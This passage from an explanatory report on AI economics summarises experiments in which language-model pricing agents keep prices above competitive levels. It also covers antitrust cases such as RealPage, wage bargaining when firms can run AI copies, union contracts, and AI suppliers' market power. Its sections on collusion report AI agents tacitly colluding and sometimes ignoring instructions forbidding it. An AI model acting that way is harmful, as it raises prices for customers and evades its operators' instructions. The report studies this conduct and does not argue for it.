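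A seller can profit from using a different model than its rivals. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and captured 87% of the extra profit, while the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 and captured 59%. Once prices had settled, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about a fifth of the time. On these averages, two of four Gemini sellers would gain by switching to DeepSeek, but if the other two followed, all four would drop to 24%. Firms choosing independently might therefore end up with a mix of models, and their customers would still pay far more than the competitive price. Lee expects the ranking of models to change as companies update them, and stronger models may behave differently.

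### What brings prices down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers, their goals and the information they had. Most of their tests used DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| One patient copy, one focused on short-term profit | 10% |
| Two copies, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
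| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Four patient copies | 11% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |

Two firms can thus use the same model and still compete fairly hard if they give it different goals or different data. A difference in model size hardly reduced collusion, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Collusion nearly disappeared with five sellers, although results for three or more sellers are not strictly comparable with those for two, because the competitive price falls as sellers are added. High prices attract new firms, and these results suggest a few entrants could be enough to bring prices down, but each test kept the number of sellers fixed.

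How a firm uses its model also matters. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical products, so the cheapest seller won every customer. Copies that saw the full price history and set a new price every round could keep prices high, but when copies that saw only a summary and chose a pricing plan for many rounds at once faced each other, their prices moved toward the competitive level.

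Instructions have less predictable effects. Fish and colleagues told copies to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price barely changed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which instructions forbidding collusion did not reduce it but outside enforcement did.

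### When copies do the buying

Clients can use AI too. Hadfield and Koh expect AI buyers to intensify competition because they can search more easily than people. Suppose AI buyers notice firm A's price cut so quickly that A gets 190 clients instead of 160. Its temporary gain rises from $800 to $1,700 a month, and the cut is now worthwhile for any firm that values next month's dollar at less than 67 cents. But B's copy has access to the same price information. If B matches the cut before clients have time to move, A has no reason to cut its price, even if clients search better.

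Competition can also weaken when buyers are copies of the same model. Hadfield and Koh note that buyers' mistakes have little effect on prices if the mistakes are independent and cancel out. Copies of one model may instead share a preference for a particular supplier or marketplace, which could then raise its prices without losing many customers.

If copies of one model negotiate for both the buyer and the seller, how the gains are split depends on the model. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts. When both sides used the same model, buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The level of patience assigned to each side in its instructions affected the split even more.

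### When the supplier designs the pricing

*The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which a company that supplies pricing software to most of an industry does not build in high prices, even though more profitable customers could pay higher fees. A firm will pay only for what the software adds to its own profit. If the software kept every subscriber's prices high, a firm that did not subscribe would benefit too, because it could undercut the rest.

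In Harrington's model, the supplier of pricing software leaves the average price at the competitive level. It makes money by adjusting prices to demand more than independent firms would, raising them further in strong markets and lowering them further in weak ones. It can threaten to cut off subscribers that ignore its recommendations. The model assumes that each firm is too small to influence the market and that nobody has agreed to collude. Harrington discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over such software had retained him.

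Harrington, however, warns in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a supplier may have reason to recommend high prices even without its customers' knowledge. A supplier could also raise prices without meaning to. If it tested new versions of its model on a whole market and kept the one that earned its customers the most, it would favor a model that behaved like Claude in Lee's experiment over one that behaved like DeepSeek.

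### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, so high prices alone are not illegal. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative breaks no competition law in most countries. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that US cases over pricing algorithms have so far involved alleged agreements. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement.

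Pricing software that rivals share is harder to classify. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) suggests asking whether the firms knew that the supplier was helping them collude. It also distinguishes a supplier that designs software for collusion from one that gives every firm the same learning program, whose copies then happen to collude.

The most prominent cases concern RealPage, a US company whose software recommends apartment rents. The Justice Department and several states accused it of collecting confidential data from competing landlords and using it to push up rents. A federal judge has given final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. RealPage argued that its settlement with the federal government ended the states' claims, but the states disputed this, according to Law360's *States Say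 DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

The court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). One landlord, LivCor, settled with the states for $7 million and will stop using other landlords' confidential data to set rents. A separate case in the District of Columbia will no longer go to trial in March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

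These lawsuits depend heavily on the sharing of confidential data. Accounting firms that rent the same general-purpose model and give it only their own records would be much harder to prosecute. They would face a greater legal risk if they all chose the model because they expected it to keep prices stable.

*Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion*, in Economic Policy, describes Harrington's proposed test for whether firms have agreed to adopt the same pricing software. If they have, the prices it sets should rise as more firms adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than other firms. The test would not catch copies that collude without an agreement. To detect those, Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing software in simulated markets. The experiments with language models imply that such tests would have to cover the instructions, data and rival models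 that a firm's copies will encounter, because the same model can compete in one setting and collude in another.

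## How do copies change what workers can bargain for?

An employer that can run an AI copy loses less when wage talks with a worker fail, so it can offer her less even if it never replaces her. In a fully competitive market, her pay would match the cost of the compute she saves. But finding a new job or a new employee takes time, so a worker and her employer usually gain something by staying together, and they have to divide that gain.

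The standard rule, which economists call Nash bargaining, gives the worker her fallback plus a share of the gain that remains after both fallbacks:

wage = W + b × (Y − W − F),

where Y is what the worker and the firm produce together, W is the worker's fallback, F is the firm's fallback and b is the worker's share. The table assumes an equal split, so b is 1/2.

| Situation | Y | W | F | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
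| No AI | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| A copy could do the same work for 60 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| The worker and a copy work together | 160 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

In the second row, the firm could earn 100 − 60 = 40 without the worker. Her wage falls by 20, although she does the same work as before and no copy runs. In the third row, she and the copy together produce 160 after paying for compute, while the copy alone would still earn the firm 40. She earns more than she did before AI because the copy adds 60 to what they produce together but only 40 to the firm's fallback.

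Her own fallback can change too. If other employers also run copies and her next-best offer drops to 30, the wage in the second row falls to 45. If she can rent copies herself and earn 70 from her own clients, the wage in the third row rises to 95.

The rule assumes that pay adjusts. Suppose a contract or custom holds the wage at 70. The firm will then run the copy for 60 and let the worker go, even though her best alternative is worth only 40. The economy therefore spends 60 on compute to free labor worth 40. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms automate too much for this reason, because a wage premium makes hiring look more expensive than it is.

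### Replacements that arrive at once

Ordinary automation also improves a firm's fallback when workers leave, but slowly. A factory that loses its welders has to order, install and program robots, and a firm that loses an accountant has to find and train another. Both lose output in the meantime, which gives the remaining staff some leverage. Fully skilled AI copies can start the same day, in any number the firm can afford.

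Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, show how much pay can depend on this delay. In their model, workers bargain one at a time, and any of them can reopen talks or quit before production starts. The firm cannot train a replacement in time. If someone leaves, it loses her output and must also pay the others more, because each of them has become harder to do without. With n workers, the wage is

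w(n) = [f(n) + (n − 1) × w(n − 1) + W]/(n + 1),

where f(n) is the output that the last worker adds.

The table applies this formula to an accounting firm whose first accountant adds 100 and whose additional accountants each add 20 less than the one before. The last two columns extend the model by letting the firm immediately fill any position with a copy that costs 60.

| Accountants | Output the last one adds | Wage, no copies | Profit, no copies | Wage, with copies | Profit, with copies |
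|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 80 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 60 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 46.0 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 43.3 | 83.3 | 40.7 | 96.7 |

Without copies, an accountant earns more when she has fewer colleagues. Once copies are available, a firm with up to three accountants can replace any of them with a copy for 60, so the others cannot demand higher pay when one leaves. Each therefore earns 50, halfway between her fallback of 40 and the 60 that a copy costs.

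Copies also weaken a firm's incentive to hire extra workers to hold down pay. Without copies, the firm employs a fifth accountant whose work adds only 20, although she could earn 40 elsewhere. Her presence makes the other four easier to replace, which lowers their pay from 50 to 43.3 and raises profit by 3.3. With copies available, hiring her raises profit by only 0.7.

Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, found a mistake in the theory as published in Stole and Zwiebel's *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996). In the sequence of negotiations described in the 1996 paper, workers who negotiate early would get more than those who negotiate later, because part of an early raise comes out of later colleagues' pay. The theory's wage formula still gives the wages that nobody has a reason to renegotiate. It also holds exactly if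 a worker who rejects the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue.

### Strikes

Workers can earn more by threatening to leave together. Without copies, four accountants who bargain separately earn 50 each. Together they produce 280, their fallback incomes total 160, and the firm earns nothing without them, so the gain from a deal is 120. If a union splits that gain equally with the firm, each accountant earns 55.

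If the firm can run copies, it would earn 60 from two of them during a strike. The gain from a settlement is then only 60, and each accountant gets 47.5. They would each get 46 by bargaining separately, so the union adds 1.5 to each one's pay instead of 5.

A firm can use copies to replace staff who walk out only if it has already connected the copies to its records, tested them and secured enough computing power. If it starts preparing when the walkout begins, it faces the same delays as with any other new technology. Workers therefore have more leverage before the firm installs such a system than afterward.

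Workers' bargaining power also depends on whether a firm can deliver its work without the tasks that copies cannot do. Suppose copies can do 90% of an accounting firm's work, but a licensed accountant must sign every set of accounts. If the licensed accountants strike, the firm cannot deliver anything. If the other 10% were instead separate jobs for separate clients, the firm would keep most of its revenue during a strike.

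### A threat that firms may never carry out

Even a chance that a firm could automate a job can lower the wage. Suppose that if talks fail, the firm in the first example has a one-in-four chance of being able to use a copy that earns it 40. Its fallback is then worth 10 on average, and the wage falls from 70 to 65. Many workers could therefore accept lower pay even if few firms automate.

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, build this threat into a model of the US economy. A firm with an unfilled job draws a random cost of automating it. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine. Otherwise, it looks for a worker. When it finds one, its fallback in wage talks is the value of leaving the job open, which includes the chance to automate it later.

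In standard models, technology that makes workers more productive also raises their pay, as Leduc and Liu (2019) explain in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*. The threat of automation weakens that link. During a boom, firms compete for scarce workers, which pushes wages up. But automation also becomes more profitable, which gives firms a better alternative to hiring and holds wages down. The option to automate also helps workers by making an unfilled job more valuable to firms, so firms create more jobs and people find work more easily. Total employment could therefore rise or fall.

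An earlier draft, Leduc and Liu's *Robots or Workers?* (2020), fitted the model to US data on unemployment, job vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. In the model, workers and firms split the gain equally, and a machine produced as much as a worker but cost 98% of the value of its output to run. The draft also tested whether the threat of automation has the same effect as weaker bargaining skill, by removing the threat and halving the workers' share of the gain instead. Wages still rose in a boom caused by firms valuing future profits more, whereas they fell slightly when the threat was present.

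The published paper concludes that the threat helps explain why unemployment and vacancies fluctuate so much more than wages. According to an online summary of a 2023 draft, also titled *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people would fluctuate 36% less relative to wages without the threat. In the 2020 draft, the reduction was more than 75%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is built. In a version of the model described in Leduc and Liu's *Online Appendix* (2023), machines replace less skilled workers but make skilled ones more productive, and better machines widen the pay gap between them.

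In the main model, firms can automate only unfilled jobs. The 2020 draft also includes a version in which firms can automate filled jobs, but it fits the data much worse. Limiting automation to unfilled jobs is reasonable for modeling past automation, but an AI copy might take over a filled job as easily as an unfilled one.

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined US survey data with an index of how easily firms could automate each occupation. The threat of automation appeared to lower wages even where firms had not automated, and the effect was stronger where more workers belonged to unions. In *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, Byambasuren (2025) found that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of eastern Germany with weaker unions. These results may be compatible, since union members often have a larger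 wage premium to lose, while a strong union can make it harder for employers to take it away. Both studies concern older technology, and occupations that are easy to automate may have low pay for other reasons.

### Training a replacement

To copy what a particular worker knows, a firm needs a record of how she works. Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, ask when she would help to create one. In their model, she can train an "AI twin" on her own examples and corrections. Her manager sees whether a job turns out well but not how hard she tried. She could leave the work to the twin, so the manager has to offer a bonus for success that makes effort worthwhile:

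bonus = c/(p − q),

where c is the cost of her effort, p is the chance of success when she makes the effort, and q is the chance when the twin works alone. After subtracting the cost of her effort, she gains c × q/(p − q) on average. The table uses invented figures and assumes that a good result is worth 120 more to the firm than a bad one.

| Effect of training | Twin's success alone | Success with her effort | Cost of her effort | Her gain |
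|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40% | 80% | 10 | 10 |
| Her work becomes easier | 40% | 80% | 5 | 5 |
| The twin improves | 60% | 90% | 10 | 20 |
| The twin improves further | 70% | 90% | 10 | 0 (replaced) |

Training that makes her work easier lowers her gain, because the manager can then motivate her with a smaller bonus. She does better if the twin's own success rate rises faster than their joint rate, because good results are then weaker evidence that she tried, and the manager must offer a larger bonus. In the last row, though, her effort would cost the manager 45 on average and add only 24, so he uses the twin alone.

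A worker who foresees this will often train the twin less than she could, even though full training would produce the most value. A worker who thinks only about the present may welcome the training that saves her the most effort and later lose her job to the twin. The risk is greatest where a good result is worth little more than a bad one.

The model has only one worker, but colleagues often know the same things. Suppose a firm offers $2,000 to any of its 100 accountants who will record her methods, and one good record would let it cut everyone's pay by $5,000 a year. An accountant who expects a colleague to accept has reason to accept too, since her pay will be cut either way. If they all accept, together they receive $200,000 and lose $500,000 a year. They can avoid this loss only if they can agree to refuse together.

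### Bargaining over information

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and others whose work AI companies use pool their rights in organizations that negotiate with those companies over payment, permitted uses and reporting. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price toward zero, and people who produce it on their own struggle to get paid.

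Competition law is one obstacle, since an agreement among independent sellers can look like price fixing. Vincent and colleagues want governments to say which joint ventures are legal and to create exemptions where necessary. They also call for better methods of estimating how much particular data improve a model, which would help both sides set a price. They doubt that regulation alone would work, because AI companies have political influence and governments would have to coordinate across borders. Open models would not be enough either if they lagged behind the best models or if people needed a lot of capital to profit from them.

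Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies would also benefit, because people supply better information when they share in the gains. But the bargaining formula also applies to the companies. If 99 of 100 accountants refuse to share a common method and the last one sells it, the company has what it needs. A coalition has more leverage if its members keep producing new material, such as news, because it can withhold future work even after a company has trained on the old. Employees face a further problem because their employer usually owns the records they create at work, so a union contract may be more useful to them than a data organization.

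### What unions have won

Hollywood unions have already bargained over copies. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract that followed, AI output could not count as a writer's work, and studios could not require writers to use AI. The contract did not settle whether companies could train models on scripts.

In the same year, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule for digital replicas of actors hired for a film. A studio needed the actor's consent and had to pay her for the days she would have worked in person. A replica saved the studio little or nothing on her pay, so it did little to improve the studio's fallback if negotiations failed. The contract gave less protection against synthetic performers that do not resemble any particular actor. Studios only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using them.

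SAG-AFTRA's video game performers went on strike in July 2024 and approved a new contract a year later. The contract lets them suspend their consent to new material from their digital replicas during a strike, so an employer can't replace a striking performer with her own replica.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts had a different source of leverage. Their three-day strike in October 2024 closed ports from Maine to Texas, and employers could not quickly move the cargo elsewhere. Their six-year contract, approved in 2025, bans fully automated equipment.

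### Scarce as well as impossible to copy

A worker who controls something an AI cannot copy still has little leverage if the firm can get it cheaply from someone else. Suppose an accounting firm's AI copies prepare accounts worth 500 after compute costs, and the law requires a licensed accountant to sign them. If the firm has only one licensed accountant and cannot find another before the deadline, its fallback is zero and she can get 270. If another would sign for 50, the firm's fallback is 450 and she gets only 45.

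As copies take over preparing accounts, more licensed accountants may compete to sign them. Workers will gain most if they control something the firm needs and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a famous actor's face or a client's personal trust. A partner whose clients would follow her to another firm gains bargaining power because she could take their business with her and her employer would lose it. The accountants' legal protection is less secure, since a government could change the rule that requires a human signature.

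### Losses that fall on other firms

Even workers with strong leverage can bargain only over what their own employer stands to gain or lose. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that automation also harms other firms, because laid-off workers buy less from them.

Suppose seven firms in an industry pay workers 100 per task, and a copy costs 30, so automating a task saves 70. A displaced worker recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task costs the industry 35 in sales, but the firm that automates it loses only a seventh of that, or 5. If the extra cost of integrating AI rises evenly from 0 for the first task to 100 for the last, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

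Suppose the workers at each firm win severance pay of 20 per automated task. Automation becomes less attractive, and displaced workers spend some of the severance on the industry's products. Each firm automates 46% of its tasks, but with severance in place, the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated 25%. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. Closing it would take severance of 70 per task, which is everything a firm saves by automating the task.

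Workers at one firm cannot negotiate over the rest of the loss because it falls on the owners of rival firms. The firms could agree to automate less, but each would profit from breaking the agreement, and none can easily see how much its rivals automate. If only four of the seven cooperated, they would still automate 50% of their tasks, and the other three would benefit from their restraint. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favor a tax on each automated task. In the example without severance, the tax would be 30. The problem grows with the number of firms and disappears under a monopoly, because the single firm bears the whole loss.

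The argument depends on the lost spending not returning. In the basic model, owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. The gap would shrink if they spent some of it there, or if displaced workers quickly found equally good jobs. If those workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give reasons to expect a lasting loss, such as rich households buying different goods, but do not measure its size.

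Their case against bargaining is also weaker for a union that covers a whole industry, as in Hollywood or the ports. Such a union can set the same limits for every employer, and its members can see how much each automates. It would still have little control over new firms that hire no union members or rely entirely on copies.

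## Who gains when the supplier of AI labor has market power?

An employer that replaces its staff with copies of an AI model has fewer workers to negotiate with, but it now depends on the company that owns the model. That company can withhold every copy at once, as a union of the whole staff could, while an employee who wants more money can usually withhold only her own work. The company can also raise the price for all its customers on the same day.

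### Trading staff for a supplier

Suppose an accounting firm spends $1 million a year on a team that matches invoices. A model owner offers copies of its model that do the same work for $400,000 a year, and the firm lets the team go. While it had the team, the firm would have paid at most $1 million a year for the copies. To replace them with people now, it would also have to spend, say, $500,000 on recruiting and training. If the new team would last five years, that adds $100,000 a year, so the model owner could charge up to $1.1 million a year before the firm switched back.

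The same can happen to a whole country. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn of "capability loss", in which a country gives up skills that are expensive to rebuild and then has less leverage over the price of imported AI.

A second supplier limits the price much more than the threat of rehiring does. If a rival offers equally good copies for $500,000 a year and switching would cost the equivalent of $50,000 a year, the first supplier can't charge more than $550,000. An open-weight model offers further protection because its developer can't take back a file the firm has downloaded. A long contract can fix the price, but only until it expires and often only for a set amount of work.

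Several suppliers changed their terms in 2026. Until June, a quick question to Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, could cost a customer as much as an hours-long coding session. GitHub (2026) then began charging by the token. It kept the price of a business subscription at $19 a month, including $19 of usage, with a promotional $30 of usage through August. It also stopped letting customers who had used up their allowance continue on a cheaper model. Heavy users could therefore pay much more. GitHub said it had been absorbing much of the rising cost of inference, so the change alone is not evidence of market power.

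In April, Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw, another developer's agent tool, under its flat-rate subscriptions and required OpenClaw users to pay by the token. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who blamed limited capacity and said the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. The chip shortage makes that explanation plausible, but the change also favored Anthropic's own tools over a competitor's.

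Large customers often promise to spend a certain amount each year in return for a discount. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic takes a hard line on discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026) reports that these customers must then negotiate a new agreement or pay higher prices. A customer that loses a 20% discount pays 25% more per token, and customers are most likely to lose it when they have given the AI more work than they planned.

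Competition has limited these increases. OpenAI has offered more flexible terms, and PYMNTS's *Soaring AI Costs Push Enterprise Buyers to Cheaper Chinese Models* (2026) describes how rising fees created an opening for Chinese developers. Some large customers have also resisted when renewing annual contracts, according to The Information's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*.

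### AI as an import

Athey and Scott Morton ask what happens to a whole economy if one supplier has no such rivals. They treat AI as an input that a country buys from a foreign monopolist, so the fees leave the country. This assumption fits countries without an AI industry, and Athey and Scott Morton suggest it may also approximate a country where few people share in AI companies' profits.

The main model has two sectors, and only one can use AI. Each firm in that sector either adopts AI or keeps its old method. Adoption completely replaces one type of worker, and the displaced workers all move to the other sector. Their wages fall because each additional worker there adds less output than the one before.

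Suppose preparing a set of accounts takes an hour of work from an accountant, who earns $40 an hour, and an hour from a clerk, who earns $30. AI can replace the clerk. The supplier charges a usage fee for each set of accounts and may also charge each firm a fixed access fee. Once every firm has adopted AI, the clerks crowd into other work and their wage falls to $20.

Without an access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of at most $20, because a firm that gave up AI could now hire a clerk for $20, down from the old wage of $30. By displacing workers, the supplier worsens their fallback options, which makes them cheaper to hire back and limits what it can charge.

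An access fee lowers this limit, since a firm can avoid that fee too by giving up AI. Athey and Scott Morton call the highest fees that firms will accept the adoption frontier:

usage fee ≤ m × [F/(F + φ)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − s.

Here m is the cost of a set of accounts without AI at the new wages ($60), s is the cost of the accountant's time ($40), F is a firm's other fixed costs and φ is the access fee. The number σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The table sets σ to 3 and keeps wages and total spending constant, although in the full model the fees affect both. It also leaves out the supplier's costs.

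| Access fee, as a share of other fixed costs | Highest usage fee | Number of firms | Supplier's revenue per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20.00 | 100 | $22.20 |
| 31% | $12.40 | 76 | $23.70 |
| 44% | $10.00 | 69 | $23.50 |
| 125% | $0 | 44 | $18.50 |

The supplier earns the most in the second row, where it charges both fees. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges both and sets them as high as firms will accept.

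If a regulator caps the usage fee at $10, the supplier can raise its access fee to 44% and lose only about 20 cents per $100 of sales. Each set of accounts becomes cheaper, but fewer firms can afford to stay open, so customers have less choice. If wages and spending stay constant, these two effects cancel out in the model, and customers gain nothing from the cap. Athey and Scott Morton therefore recommend regulating both fees. They also favor training displaced workers and spending more public money on services that could employ them, such as teaching and nursing, but warn that taking too much of the supplier's profit could discourage innovation.

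### How workers can lose twice

Athey and Scott Morton show that a worker who competes with AI can lose when it becomes cheap and lose again when its price rises. The second loss is contrary to what economists usually expect, which is that a worker benefits when a machine she competes with becomes more expensive.

Suppose the clerk spends 30% of her pay on services from the sector that uses AI. If competition keeps the usage fee at $5, a set of accounts costs $45 to produce instead of $70. Her wage falls from $30 to $20, but because prices are lower, that $20 buys what about $22.80 did before. If a monopolist then raises the fee to just under $20, her wage buys only what $21 did before. She does not get her old job back, because AI is still slightly cheaper than a clerk.

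The first loss occurs when the clerk's wage falls by more than the lower prices save her. The second depends on firms keeping AI after the price rises and on households spending enough in that sector for its prices to matter. It also depends on the rest of the economy, because a higher fee shrinks the sector that uses AI and some accountants must look for work elsewhere too. Their arrival does little to raise clerks' pay if employers there can easily use accountants in place of clerks. But if the two have to work together, more accountants make each clerk more productive, and her wage may rise enough to make up for the higher prices.

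Athey and Scott Morton show what could happen, but not how likely it is or how large either loss would be. They acknowledge that open models and rivals that catch up quickly could limit a supplier's power. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, part of the fees would also become domestic income.

### Tucker on how AI makes money

The MIT economist Catherine Tucker published a *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare"* (2025). In an interview for Technology Policy Institute's *Monetizing AI* (2025), she described the fear of a "double whammy", in which workers lose their jobs and a monopolist then takes the gains from AI. She argued that whether this happens depends on how AI companies earn money, and that people usually assume a monthly subscription whose price can rise without limit.

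Tucker compares AI to the internet of the late 1990s, when people worried that Microsoft would charge companies such as Disney large sums for a prominent place in its browser's menu of "channels", which would have driven out smaller publishers. The menus soon disappeared, and advertising paid for much of the internet instead. If advertising paid for AI, its effect on users would depend largely on how much they disliked the ads. If other businesses bought most AI, the effect would depend on competition among AI suppliers and among those businesses. Tucker was optimistic about competition because newcomers had entered the market more easily than people expected.

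Her objection is stronger for chatbots than for AI labor. Advertising is unlikely to fund thousands of hours of work for an accounting firm, and Athey and Scott Morton already study AI that businesses buy. But the form of the fee matters, as GitHub's customers found when it began charging for usage.

### What should a socially minded supplier charge?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their investors. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculate how such a company should price AI if it has a monopoly. They start from the same rule for the most profitable price as Firooz and colleagues and add a factor M for the company's other aims:

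(price − marginal cost)/price = M/ε,

where ε is customers' sensitivity to price. A company that cares only about profit has an M of 1. If ε is 3, its price is 1.5 times marginal cost. A company willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy has an M of 1/2, and its price is only 1.2 times marginal cost. A company that also wants to protect workers' pay has a reason to raise M, because a higher price slows the spread of AI.

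Lehr and Restrepo apply the rule to 525 US occupations, assuming AI can do each job for half what people cost. AI and people do identical work in their model, so workers' pay falls to the price of AI. The last column of the table shows the result for a job that paid $40 an hour.

| What the company values | Markup at first | Markup in the long run | Hourly pay at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and overall welfare | 1.15 | 1.20 | $23.00 |
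| Profit only | 1.32 | 1.50 | $26.40 |
| Profit and stable pay | Above 1.32 | 1.50 | Above $26.40 |

The profit-seeking company charges less at first because people still compete with its AI for the work. Lehr and Restrepo assume that about 4% of these workers move to other jobs each year, which gradually weakens that competition. As workers leave, there are also fewer to protect, so a company that values stable pay eventually sets the same price as one that wants only profit. A company that values profit, welfare and stability starts with a markup of 1.33 on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 1.15 on AI that replaces well-paid ones, and both markups move to 1.20 in the long run.

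Concern for the poor hardly changes these prices. Many low-paid workers live with someone who earns more, and the average US cashier lives in a household near the middle of the income distribution. Higher AI prices would therefore be a poorly targeted way to help poor families.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded AI monopolist should mostly avoid using its market power, except perhaps in the first few years. They also argue against taxing a monopolist's AI, because its high prices already protect workers at customers' expense. If several suppliers compete, prices are already close to cost, and protecting workers becomes a stronger reason to keep prices from falling further. Lehr and Restrepo leave out catastrophic risks from AI and assume that the monopolist can serve everyone who wants to buy at the lower price, which would have been difficult during the chip shortage earlier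 this year.

The two papers disagree about whether expensive AI helps the workers it replaces. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a higher price leads firms to use less AI, which supports the pay of people who do the same work. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, firms have already reorganized around AI and will not rehire anyone after a small price rise. Athey and Scott Morton's assumption seems more realistic for an employer that has dismissed a whole team, while Lehr and Restrepo's better fits one that still assigns some of the same work to people.

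### Spending that leaves the region

A supplier can harm a local economy even if it charges a fair price. In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), service firms choose between keeping a team of specialists who work with AI and letting AI do most of the work. The team lets a firm earn more on each sale, but the firm must pay salaries even when business is slow. Staff spend much of their pay locally, while AI fees go to a supplier elsewhere.

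Suppose each accounting firm in a city can either pay a team $100,000 or replace the whole team with AI. A firm that keeps its team spends 10% of its sales on AI, and an automated firm spends 60%. Clients from outside the city spend $160,000 at each firm. Workers spend 60% of their wages on local services, and all the firms' owners live elsewhere. Each firm sells $220,000 of services if they all keep their teams, but only $160,000 if they all automate. The table shows one firm's profit.

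| What the other firms do | Profit if this firm keeps a team | Profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $98,000 | $88,000 |
| Automate | $44,000 | $64,000 |

Each firm does best when it makes the same choice as the others. If they have all automated, none will rebuild its team alone, although all would earn more if they rebuilt together. Firms may therefore automate just because they expect others to.

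In the model, the supplier's fee does not affect this choice. A higher fee also raises the costs of competitors that rely entirely on AI, so firms with a better service can raise their own prices in proportion.

Local ownership helps only in some cases. If residents owned all the firms in the example, they would spend enough of the profit locally that a single firm would gain by rebuilding its team. But if outside clients spent only $120,000 per firm, the city could get stuck without those teams even with local owners, because the AI fees would still leave the city.

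Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California and China that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would stop once every firm had a team again, unlike the lasting automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor. But if few teams are left, rebuilding them may cost more than it is worth.

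Banerjee and Wang assume that human teams still add enough quality to be worth their pay when business is good. The trap becomes less likely if displaced workers soon find other jobs and keep spending locally, and it disappears if AI alone becomes good enough that every firm prefers it. Banerjee and Wang do not measure how common the trap would be in real cities.

### How the gains divide

The economist Justin Wolfers gives an extreme example of market power in an interview quoted in Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong*. If AI can do the work of someone who earns $500 a week, a monopoly AI supplier can charge the employer $499, leaving the employer only $1 better off. If AI companies compete but all need one company's chips, the chip maker can take the gain instead.

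Wolfers's example leaves out customers, who buy more when prices fall. Suppose 100 people each earn $40 an hour and stay in their jobs, while a copy can do an hour of the same work for $20 of computing. As in Lehr and Restrepo's calculations, customers buy eight times as much if the price halves. The table shows total gains and losses for each hour that the 100 people work, excluding the cost of training the model.

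| | Competition everywhere | Model owner has market power | Employer has market power | Both have market power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price to customers | $20.00 | $26.40 | $30.00 | $34.25 |
| Workers' hourly pay | $20.00 | $26.40 | $20.00 | $22.83 |
| Customers | +$6,000 | +$2,590 | +$1,560 | +$730 |
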